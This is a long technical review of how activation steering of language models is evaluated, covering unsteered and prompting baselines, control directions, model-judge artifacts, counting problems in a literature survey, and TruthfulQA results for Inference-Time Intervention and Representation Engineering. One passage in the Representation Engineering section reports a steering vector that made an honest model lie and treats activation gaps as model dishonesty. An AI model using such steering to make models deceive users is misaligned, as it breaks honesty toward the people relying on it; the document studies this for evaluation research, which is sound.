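# Missing baselines and judge artifacts in activation steering evaluations

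## How activation steering works and how its effect is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights, which the model learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, to make them refuse more or fewer requests, and to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Steering avoids the compute needed for retraining, and a single number controls its strength. Researchers can also use it to test whether an internal pattern influences a behaviour or only accompanies it.

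Measuring how well steering works is harder than steering a model. A steered model's score means little unless the reader knows how the same model scored without steering, how it would have scored with a plain instruction instead, and who or what graded the outputs.

### Editing the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It writes a reply by repeating this step. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same.

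Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how information travels through one. Each layer takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. The running total is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, compare the residual stream to the intermediate memory of a program. Anyone with access to the model's internals can write to that memory, and the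 usual way to do so is addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a positive α pushes the model toward the target behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. At α = 0 the model is unsteered. Instead of adding a vector, some methods subtract from h its component along v, so that later layers receive nothing along that direction.

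The standard recipe for v is a difference of means. A researcher collects N pairs of texts, one text in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not, runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two texts of pair i. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used a single pair. Their "Love" minus "Hate" vector, added while a model continued the words "I hate you because", turned an insult into a declaration of love. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs, and their method now goes by the initials CAA. Both texts in a CAA pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter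 at the end differs. The averaging should cancel whatever has nothing to do with the behaviour.

The vector v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including unintended differences. If the target behaviour always appears as answer A, v partly represents the letter "A", which is why Wehner and colleagues insist on randomising the order of the options. Two vectors with different names may also be nearly identical. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering toward several values at once, starts from the observation that different values can produce similar directions.

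Steering strengths are not comparable between papers, because the size of the added vector αv depends on the length of v as well as on α. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw mean difference by numbers such as 1 and −1. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) scale v to length one and express the strength in standard deviations of the activations along v.

Two other sources of steering vectors are common. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) train a small classifier on the output of each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. They then shift only the outputs of the heads where the classifier best separates true from false answers. The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. A researcher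 can steer with a feature direction from this dictionary instead of computing v from contrasting texts.

### Two runs and a score

A steering effect is the difference in score between two runs that differ only in the intervention. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs can diverge even without steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this by always taking the most probable token, so that α is the only source of difference. It also generates fresh replies at α = 0 instead of reusing earlier ones, because the same weights can behave slightly differently on different serving software. Jung and colleagues kept random sampling but used the same random seeds for the steered and unsteered runs.

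The choice of settings can also distort the comparison, because researchers typically try many layers and strengths. If the steered model's reported score is the best of fifty attempts on the test questions and the unsteered model had only one attempt, the gap between their scores is partly luck. To address this in the mathematics test of *RealControlBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the settings on 60 problems and then ran the chosen configuration once on 280 others.

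Scores come from three kinds of measurement. With multiple-choice items, researchers can read the answer from the model's probabilities. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability of the answer letter that matches the behaviour, while Li and colleagues count an item as correct if the truthful answer is the most probable one. Using probabilities requires no grader and can detect shifts too small to change the chosen answer, but a shift in probability may never affect what the model writes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written answers in unsteered models. The letter a model wrote matched its most probable letter at least 98.5% of the time, except in two models, one of which declined to write any letter on up to a tenth of some question sets. Steering could make mismatches more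 common, so the check is worth repeating on steered runs.

In automatic benchmarks, the model writes freely and a fixed program scores the output. Cai and colleagues checked whether a reply was all in lowercase or contained no comma, and whether a final mathematical answer matched the reference. Turner and colleagues looked for wedding-related words. Applying their wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019, raised the success rate from about 2% to more than 90%. Such checks are repeatable but narrow, since a meaningless string of wedding words would pass.

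For honesty, tone or sycophancy in free text there is usually no such program, so researchers use a model judge, a second language model that grades the outputs. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. A judge can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon, but as Yao and colleagues put it, judging "adds a second model's behavior to the measurement". Besides the target behaviour, steered text tends to differ from unsteered text in length, fluency and repetitiveness. A judge artifact is a change in the score that occurs because the judge reacts to these other differences, even though the target behaviour has not changed.

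### One steered score, four comparisons

Suppose someone builds a vector to make a model admit when it does not know an answer. The numbers here are invented. The steered model admits ignorance on 62% of suitable test questions, and the unsteered model on 55%. A control that adds a random vector of the same length, at the same layer and strength, gives 60%. The unsteered model with a one-line instruction in the prompt reaches 70%.

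| Comparison | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Steered against unsteered | 62 − 55 = +7 points | Did the score move? |
| Steered against control direction | 62 − 60 = +2 points | Did this direction move it? |
| Steered against prompting | 62 − 70 = −8 points | Is steering the better tool? |
| Steered score against the full scale | 62 out of 100 | How high is the final score? |

Of the seven-point gain that an abstract could truthfully report, five points also appear with a random vector, perhaps because a disturbed model writes vaguer answers. At most two points can be attributed to the direction itself, and even those may be noise, because with 500 test questions the standard error of a difference between two independent percentages near 60% is about three points. Using the same questions in both runs usually shrinks that error, and several random vectors would make a better control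 than one. The steered model still bluffs on 38% of the questions.

The most important comparison depends on the claim being tested. A developer who wants a more candid product needs the prompting baseline and can largely ignore the control direction. A scientist who wants to show that the model represents its own uncertainty along v needs the control direction, because that claim fails if v does no better than a random vector. Losing to a prompt doesn't weaken the scientist's claim.

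The choice of comparison also matters in real experiments. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, to write stories with more or fewer social events (changes in relations between characters). They wrote 100 stories in each of four conditions: no steering, adding v, subtracting v, and adding a random vector at right angles to v. At the second-highest strength, adding v raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points and subtracting v lowered it by 24. The random vector also lowered it, so part of the 24-point fall would probably have occurred with any vector of that size. The 17-point rise is stronger evidence for an effect specific to v because it went in the opposite direction from the random vector's effect.

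Cai and colleagues compare steering with prompting. In their instruction-following test, the steered model receives only a question, and the vector has to produce a property such as lowercase text. Qwen3-8B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, satisfied the constraint 3.2% of the time unsteered, 38.0% with CAA and 95.6% when the prompt stated the constraint. CAA had a large effect but worked much less well than prompting. On the mathematics problems, CAA did best, scoring 83.9% against 81.4% unsteered and 79.3% with a prompt. Its lead over the unsteered model was only seven problems out of 280, and the benchmark's eight conditions do not include a control direction to show whether some other vector could do as well.

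### Base models and chat models

An unsteered baseline applies only to the model it was measured on. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with a list of similar questions, since text on the web does both. A chat model answers, often in a set style, and sometimes refuses.

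Post-training also changes the behaviours that people try to steer. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base to release, by replying to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version dropped them more often than its own base did. But the base models already deferred to a wrong claim when it came before the question in the prompt. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 training checkpoints from 30 model lines on moral questions, writing the model's first verdict for it. Most lines already yielded before post-training began. Between the base and final models, the extra rate of yielding to an opposing opinion typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some lines and falling in others. The two studies differ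 in their questions and in whose answer the user attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. In either study, the gap between a base model and the chat model trained from it can exceed the seven-point gain in the invented example, so comparing a chat model's steered score with a base model's unsteered score would not show whether steering had any effect.

The strength of the prompting baseline also depends on the model. Turner and colleagues, who reused baselines from an earlier paper, report toxicity scores for OPT, a base model from Meta, of 0.134 unsteered, 0.112 steered and 0.200 with prompting, so prompting made the text more toxic. Base models are bad at following instructions, which makes it easier for a steering method to beat prompting on a base model than on a chat model.

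### Seven audit items

A reader can check any steering claim by looking for seven facts, the audit items.

| Audit item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | The same model's score at strength zero, on the same prompts, with the same settings and grader |
| Prompting baseline | The score when the prompt asks for the behaviour and nobody steers |
| Control direction | The score under a vector not meant to carry the concept, applied in the same way |
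| Grading method | Answer probabilities, an automatic check or a model judge |
| Check of the judge against people | Whether people graded a sample too, and whether it included steered text |
| Exact model | Name, size and version, and whether it is a base or a chat model |
| Off-target cost | What steering did to abilities, fluency or behaviour it was not meant to change |

A judge model needs to be checked on steered outputs as well as unsteered ones. Jung and colleagues used an OpenAI model to find and label the events in their stories, and three people reviewed its work on 30 of them. At least two of the three accepted 91.9% of the events the model identified. However, all 30 stories were unsteered. Nobody checked the labels on steered stories, some of which broke down into repetition or contained no events at the highest steering strength.

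The list includes "exact model" because steering results often don't transfer from one model to another. When Jung and colleagues tried the same procedure on Google's Gemma, both plus v and minus v lowered the share of social events at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, while the original studies had used a handful. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

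Off-target effects alone can reverse a conclusion about whether steering worked. Cai and colleagues used CAA to shorten the written reasoning on mathematics problems of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The reasoning became 19% shorter, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting the model to be brief cut the length by 30% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

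## What surveys of the steering literature have counted

Wehner and colleagues' survey of more than 130 papers is the most extensive count of how steering papers report their results. It gives figures for three of the seven audit items: the prompting baseline, negative off-target effects and the kind of model. Its main finding is that steering controls behaviour better than prompting in about three quarters of the papers that compare the two.

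### How Wehner and colleagues found and coded the papers

Wehner and colleagues first looked for work citing three early papers. They then searched for phrases such as "activation steering" and "representation engineering" together with "language model", and checked the citations of the relevant papers they found. They ran the search in September 2024 and claim complete coverage only up to 31 August of that year. The survey also includes many later papers, but the share of the later literature they represent is unknown.

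The survey covers representation engineering, which is broader than activation steering. It includes papers whose methods identify how a trained language model represents a concept and then change the model's intermediate representations to control its behaviour. Most of these methods edit activations, but some train or edit the weights, so the survey's totals include methods close to ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour).

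They read the literature once to develop their categories and a second time, exhaustively, to code each paper. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped extract information, but they did not trust it to do this faithfully, so they also read every paper themselves and confirmed its answers. They give no rate of agreement between coders, so a reader can't tell how many entries depended on one person's judgement.

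### Capability costs and model types

Wehner and colleagues say that only 35% of papers report how steering changed the model's general capabilities, but they don't give the number of papers. It would be about 30 if they calculated the percentage from the 87 papers for which they tabulate publication statistics, and about 45 if they used the whole collection. They also call the loss of capabilities "rather small", but they base that judgement on the minority of papers that measured the loss, and researchers who expect little damage may be more willing to measure it.

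Of the 229 experiments the survey counted by model type, 164 used models labeled as base models and 65 used models trained on human preferences. Because only preference training separates the two groups, a model that had learned to follow instructions only from example conversations might count as a base model. Nine of the ten most popular models had between 7 and 13 billion weights, and eight of the ten were Llama models or derived from them. The survey's totals therefore describe experiments on a narrow set of models that were already small for 2024.

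### Testing the three-quarters headline

Wehner and colleagues gave each paper one vote when comparing steering with other ways of controlling a model, namely prompting, fine-tuning and decoding methods (which adjust the probabilities of the next token after the model has computed them). They averaged each paper's results over its tasks, then recorded whether steering did better than, as well as or worse than the strongest method of each type.

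| Steering compared with | Controlling the behaviour (better / equal / worse) | Keeping capabilities (better / equal / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

The survey's counts don't quite match each other. Its text gives 24 papers that compare steering with prompting, and the headline figure of 75% is 18 of those 24. The table adds up to 25 papers, which would make the figure 72%. For fine-tuning, the text gives 25 papers and the table 26. An appendix meant to make the count reproducible lists only 20 entries for prompting, and one of them appears twice.

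The appendix list omits three works that the survey cites as cases where prompting did better: the truthfulness paper by Li and colleagues, a 2024 paper on adaptive steering by Tianlong Wang and colleagues, and AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tested steering methods and prompting on 500 concepts. The discrepancy of one paper hardly matters, but these omissions might, because the table may leave out the same works. If it does, adding them would lower steering's share to 18 out of 28, or 64%.

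Even if the tally had no errors, 25 papers would be a small sample. If they were a random draw from all possible comparisons, a 95% confidence interval around 72% would run from about 52% to 86%. The papers are also less independent than that calculation assumes, because so many steering papers use the same few models and test sets. And because each paper counts once, a win by half a point has the same weight as a win by 40 points.

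The choice of models may also have favoured steering. Prompting is a weak baseline on base models, and most experiments in the survey used models without preference training. Wehner and colleagues do not break down the prompting comparisons by model type, so steering's lead may shrink or disappear on chat models, which are the models people usually prompt.

Selective reporting is probably the biggest problem. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers on steering, which biases the results in favour of steering. Of the 87 papers they classified by purpose, 60 were mainly about improving steering methods, 22 about applying them, and only 3 about evaluating them. Researchers proposing a method have good reason to try many layers and steering strengths, but much less reason to improve the prompt they compare it with.

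Selective publication alone could produce the headline result. If steering and prompting each won half of all comparisons, but researchers published every win for steering and only one in three losses, steering would come out ahead in 75% of published comparisons. Nobody knows the real publication rates, but this much selection would not be extraordinary.

Comparisons between steering methods in the survey show the same bias more clearly. Several papers propose finding a steering vector by optimising the model's outputs, and report that this works better than computing the vector from contrasting texts, as CAA does. Evidence in the other direction is missing, probably because the researchers who proposed the contrasting-text methods didn't run the comparison. Of the two comparisons that Wehner and colleagues regard as unbiased, one found that contrasting texts worked better for sentiment,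 and the other found that optimisation worked better for concrete topics.

For the seven most commonly steered concepts, which include truthfulness, toxicity and refusal, the survey counts 83 successful experiments and only 2 failures. Wehner and colleagues advise readers to view this success rate critically because failed experiments are less likely to be published. They add that papers proposing a method rarely show where it fails, while neutral evaluations often find concepts that the method cannot steer, or inputs on which it steers the model in the wrong direction.

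The 75% figure reasonably summarizes what steering papers had reported by about 2024, but it is weak evidence that steering is the better tool. The survey also claims that steering harms capabilities less than prompting does. The evidence for that is even weaker, since only seven papers compared the two on capabilities and steering did better in four. Some of steering's 18 wins over fine-tuning may come from methods that are themselves a form of fine-tuning, because Wehner and colleagues count methods such as ReFT, which trains a small add-on to the model, as steering.

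### What nobody has counted

The coding list that Wehner and colleagues published covers methods, concepts, data, models and comparisons with other approaches. It includes no questions about whether a paper reports an unsteered score, tests a control direction, uses a model judge or checks that judge against human judgments, so the survey cannot show what percentage of papers do each of these.

There is only an informal remark, not a count of papers, on whether steering evaluations include an unsteered baseline. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed four properties of a good steering evaluation, one of which is a comparison with the model before intervention. Their abstract lists all four as missing from current evaluations, but in the body they write that most existing metrics already make this comparison. The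 statement in the body is more credible because it is more specific. It also fits Wehner and colleagues' definition of a successful experiment as one with a significant improvement over the uncontrolled model, which an experiment with no unsteered score could not meet.

Papers may therefore omit the unsteered baseline less often than they omit a prompting baseline, which at least 70% of the surveyed papers seem to lack, or off-target effects, which 65% leave out. Control directions are probably often missing too, though no count confirms this. Nobody has counted how often the unsteered scores that papers do report meet the full audit item.

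Later overviews have not filled the gap. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, set out the field's goals, methods and risks. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) makes a conceptual case for treating steering as a way of adapting models, and explicitly does not attempt a systematic review. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) looks at benchmarks instead of individual papers, and finds that each covers only some of the relevant questions. AxBench, for example, checks for side effects only in instruction following and fluency. As of December 2026, no known audit counts unsteered baselines, control directions, model judges or human checks across steering papers.

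The nearest figures on model judges concern research on text generation in general. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues collected 14,171 papers published at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed them to 3,334 on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. Three language models extracted the evaluation methods from each paper, and a fourth checked the combined answers. In a sample of 110 papers, the final answers on whether a paper used a model judge agreed with those of human coders 95% of the time.

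Judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge across all years, 254 (37%) explicitly compared its verdicts with human ones. In a hand-coded subset of 70 papers, the median correlation between judges and humans was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, and higher for overall quality. Steering research relies on such scores. For example, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a judge's coherence ratings on AxBench.

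These percentages may not apply to steering papers, because the sample leaves out the large machine-learning conferences and steered text can be repetitive or broken in ways that ordinary generated text is not. Still, most papers in the wider field that use a judge do not report checking it, so it is unsafe to assume that steering papers usually do.

### What a share of papers can show

Yang and colleagues found 254 papers that checked a judge against people. That is under 8% of all the papers they analysed, 37% of those that used a judge, and 59% of those that used both a judge and human graders. Only the 37% figure shows how often researchers who relied on a judge also checked it.

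The same applies to the prompting baseline. The 24 or 25 papers with a prompting comparison make up between 18% and 29% of the literature, depending on whether the base is the whole collection or the 87 papers with publication statistics. But some of the other papers study how a model represents a concept and don't need a prompting baseline. A fairer denominator would include only papers that present steering as a practical way to control a model, and nobody has counted those.

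A survey's counts also depend on its coding rules. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers on the inner mechanisms of neural networks state the assumptions that their causal claims need. Two people independently coded the same 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a section devoted to those assumptions in any paper. On the looser question of how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed in only 57% of cases, partly because they differed on whether an informal remark about limitations should count. An audit of steering papers would require similar decisions, such as whether a single sentence saying that the text "remained fluent" counts as reporting off-target effects.

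Lin and Liu also chose their papers deliberately rather than at random, and they say such a sample cannot establish how common a problem is. A random sample from a complete list could, within a margin of error, but only for the period the list covers.

Judging whether papers' claims are true is harder than counting what they report. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of language models, some of them about steering vectors. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the wording of each claim with the kind of evidence behind it. In a typical mismatch, a paper showed that an intervention changed the output and then wrote that a component "encodes" a concept. Of the claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported, or 47% if customary phrases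 did not count as overclaiming.

Joshi and colleagues caution against taking this rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. A claim that goes beyond its evidence may still be true, and careful wording doesn't rule out a bug in the experiment. Similarly, 65% of steering papers didn't measure capabilities and so could have missed a loss, but we can't tell from this figure how often a loss occurred. Finding that out requires running the missing test, as Da Silva and colleagues did when they tried published methods on many more models.

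## Truthfulness gains on TruthfulQA

Two papers from 2023 made activation steering widely known, and both relied on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Li and colleagues reported that Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on a Llama 2 model. These models are long out of date, but researchers still compare new steering methods with ITI. Both papers give the unsteered score of every model they steered, but neither gives a prompted score to compare with its headline figure. On the one model where Li and colleagues did test prompting, it beat steering.

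### What TruthfulQA rewards

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Web text often repeats that answer, so a model that imitates the web more closely can do worse on the test.

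An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claims. A model could therefore score 100% by always replying "I have no comment", so Lin and colleagues also graded whether each answer was informative. A prompt that encouraged the same GPT-3 model to be truthful raised its share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Li and colleagues use the true-and-informative score, the product of the two grades, as their main metric.

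TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version called MC1, in which each question has one true answer and usually four or five false ones. The researcher computes the probability of each answer separately, and the model gets the question right if the true answer is the most probable.

### How Inference-Time Intervention works

Li and colleagues paired the questions with their true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on every pair, then trained a classifier for each attention head on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

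In the chosen configuration, ITI edits the 48 most accurate heads. For each one, the steering direction θ is a difference of means, pointing from false answers to true ones. At every token the model writes, ITI changes the output o of each selected head:

o′ = o + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along θ. If the steering strength α is too high, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, and the true-and-informative score starts to fall.

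With directions learned from 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5% to 43.5%. Few-shot prompting, which places example questions and truthful answers in the prompt, also used 5% of the questions and reached 49.5%. Using both gave 51.4%. The two methods were almost level on truthfulness alone, at 49.1% for ITI and 49.5% for prompting, so ITI's combined score was lower because its answers were less informative. Dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score implies that about 89% of ITI's answers were informative, compared with all of the prompted ones. On multiple choice, ITI raised the score only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while prompting raised it to 32.5%.

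Li and colleagues also tested a random direction as a control. They used half of the questions at a time to find the directions and the other half to test them, and got 42.3% with ITI and 31.2% with the random direction. This is good evidence that the learned direction matters, but the control was weaker than the shared α of 20 suggests, because ITI multiplies α by the spread of activations along the chosen direction. The random direction changed the model's next-token predictions far less, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of 0.02 against 0.27 for ITI. A random vector that changed the predictions as much as ITI did would have been a stricter test.

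### Alpaca's gain beside the others

Alpaca and Vicuna are chat models trained from LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues found new directions for each instead of reusing LLaMA's. Zou and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat, a later family, and reported MC1 accuracy, so their scores are not comparable with the first three rows.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Best steered score | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
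| LLaMA-7B (base) | True and informative | 30.5% | 43.5% | 49.5% |
| Alpaca (chat) | True and informative | 32.5% | 65.1% | Not reported |
| Vicuna (chat) | True and informative | 51.5% | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | MC1 | 31.0% | 47.9% | Not reported |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | MC1 | 35.9% | 54.0% | Not reported |

With ITI, Alpaca gained 32.6 points, Vicuna 22.5 and LLaMA 13. Alpaca's low starting score doesn't explain its larger gain, since LLaMA started lower and gained less. The amount of data doesn't explain it either. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions for Alpaca and Vicuna, but LLaMA's true-and-informative score was no higher with half than with 5%. Because the experiments don't explain why the gains differ, the doubling on Alpaca is weak evidence of what ITI would do on other models. Switching from Alpaca to Vicuna without steering either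 model would have gained 19 points, more than half of Alpaca's gain from ITI.

Evasive answers don't account for Alpaca's gain, because its implied share of informative answers stayed near 98%. Vicuna's share fell from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also got worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means, assuming the usual unit, nats, that it gave the correct next token about half as much probability as before. Alpaca's cross-entropy rose by half as much.

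The missing prompting score matters most for Alpaca and Vicuna because prompting is usually a stronger baseline on chat models. Few-shot prompting added 19 points on LLaMA, and without the same test on Alpaca, we can't tell whether ITI improves it more than prompting would.

### Representation Engineering and honesty

Zou and colleagues added either "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer" to requests from a general instruction dataset unrelated to TruthfulQA, and recorded how the activations differed. Their "reading vector" is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Adding this fixed vector raised MC1 accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% on the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% on the 13B model. The 7B gain of 3.1 points could be noise, since the standard error of the difference between two independent scores at this level is about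 2.3 points on 817 questions.

The 18.1-point gain comes from a different method, the contrast vector. For each test input, Zou and colleagues ran the model under both instructions, subtracted one set of activations from the other and added a quarter of the difference at every third layer, starting in the early layers. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary run. A third method, LoRRA, scored 42.3% and 47.5%, but it trains small additions to the weights, so it is not activation steering.

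The contrast vector is computed afresh from a truthful and an untruthful instruction, so the natural baseline is the truthful instruction alone. Zou and colleagues call prompting for truthfulness "ineffective" but give no score. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that some prompts worked well on the larger model. They asked the unsteered model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale, and used the ratings to choose an answer. This scored 32.2% on the 7B model and 50.3% on the 13B model, where it was not far below the contrast vector's 54.0%. Much of the 13B model's improvement on the test was therefore available without editing activations. Asking for ratings can't replace steering in a product, however, because it doesn't make the model's ordinary answers more truthful.

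Zou and colleagues obtained the paper's highest TruthfulQA scores, up to 71.0% on the 70B model, by classifying answers from the model's activations, not by steering. They take the gap between these scores and the model's standard accuracy as a sign of dishonesty, meaning that the model represents the true answer internally but gives a false one. This claim is stronger than the MC1 evidence supports, because MC1 compares the probabilities of different wordings, and a model may assign a higher probability to a familiar superstition as text without asserting it.

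Their more direct evidence on honesty is a vector that separated statements made under instructions to be honest from those made under instructions to be dishonest, with over 90% accuracy on new examples. Adding the vector made a lying model correctly name the world's highest mountain, and subtracting it made an honest model lie. They say this worked in all cases, but they don't report how many they tried.

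### The graders and their replacements

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3 models that became TruthfulQA's standard graders for written answers. One labelled answers true or false, and the other labelled them informative or not. The truth grader, GPT-judge, was trained on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 human-labelled model answers. On answers from models left out of its training data, it usually agreed with human labels about 90% of the time or more, but agreement fell to 80% on GPT-3's long-form answers. The graders tended to mark carefully qualified answers as false and long answers as informative, so a steering method that changed the length or tone of answers could have produced a judge artifact.

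Li and colleagues checked whether the graders were biased toward steered answers by grading LLaMA-7B's steered and unsteered answers themselves, without knowing which were which. GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and the other grader slightly underestimated informativeness, but neither seemed biased toward the steered answers. Li and colleagues give no agreement rate and describe the check only for LLaMA, so it doesn't cover the answers behind the headline Alpaca result.

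By February 2024, OpenAI had shut down the GPT-3 model that the graders used. Ai2 trained replacements on Llama 2 7B and warned that these might not work well with new prompts. A Hugging Face user called 3244we released another pair based on Llama 3 8B, with reported accuracies of about 93% and 94%. Other researchers used general-purpose judges. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 only the question and the answer, and asks for a score between 0 and 1. This is risky because *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges without a reference answer agree poorly with human graders, although GPT-5.1 is newer than the judges in that study.

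TruthfulQA scores are safely comparable only within one paper and with the same grader. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) reports ITI results that differ from the originals and attributes the difference to the loss of the GPT-3 graders. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), unsteered Llama-7B has a true-and-informative score of 21.15%, against 30.5% in Li and colleagues' paper. This nine-point gap is more than two thirds of ITI's gain on LLaMA, though it may also reflect different prompts or software.

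### Answering without the question

In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. TurnTrout is Alex Turner, who also led the 2023 work on activation engineering. Since only one option can be correct, his decision tree rules out any option that would make another one true as well. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "water can be turned into wine", so the first can't be the answer. The tree also looks for the odd one out, since many of the false options paraphrase each other. A Gemini model that applied these two rules without seeing the question scored 66.6%, while random guessing would score about 22%.

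Both tricks work only if the model sees all the options together. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues scored each answer separately, so their models could not compare them. ITI's headline result is even less affected, because it comes from answers the model wrote itself. The flaw matters mainly for later studies that listed all the options in the prompt and asked the model to pick one.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible. They found that models scored similarly on the old and new versions and judged past results "likely valid". They also argue that if the extra options had given useful clues, capable models would have done better on the old version, but nearly all did better on the new one. This argument is weak because random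 guessing scores 50% with two options and less with more.

The new version still contains surface clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as answer length, hedging and negation. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The paper also provides a subset of 476 question pairs on which the classifier does little better than chance.

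These style differences matter more for the 2023 claims than the decision tree does, because they can affect answers scored one at a time. ITI learns its directions from TruthfulQA's reference answers, so θ may partly represent "contradict the question" instead of "tell the truth", and contradiction is often correct on questions built around misconceptions. Li and colleagues' tests on other datasets suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. With the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, ITI raised LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Those gains are comparable to ITI's multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA, which was 3.1 points with directions from half of the questions and 0.2 points with directions from 5%. Li and colleagues report no scores for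 written answers on the other datasets, so the larger gain in true-and-informative answers may not extend to them. Zou and colleagues took their vectors from unrelated data, but an instruction to be truthful might also make a model more likely to open with "No". Rerunning both methods on the cleaned subset would help show how much of their gains comes from contradicting the question.

### Replications on newer models

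Later tests have not found gains close to Alpaca's. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reimplemented ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no gain in answers that were both true and informative at any steering strength it tried. The unsteered model already gave such answers to 59% of the questions, so it had less room to improve than Alpaca. The test used only 100 questions, too few to rule out a gain of several points, but a 30-point gain would have been obvious. It was also not an exact replication, because the original code doesn't run on Llama 3. *The Truth Stays in the Family*, using its GPT-5.1 judge, found modest gains from ITI on Llama 2 Chat 7B.

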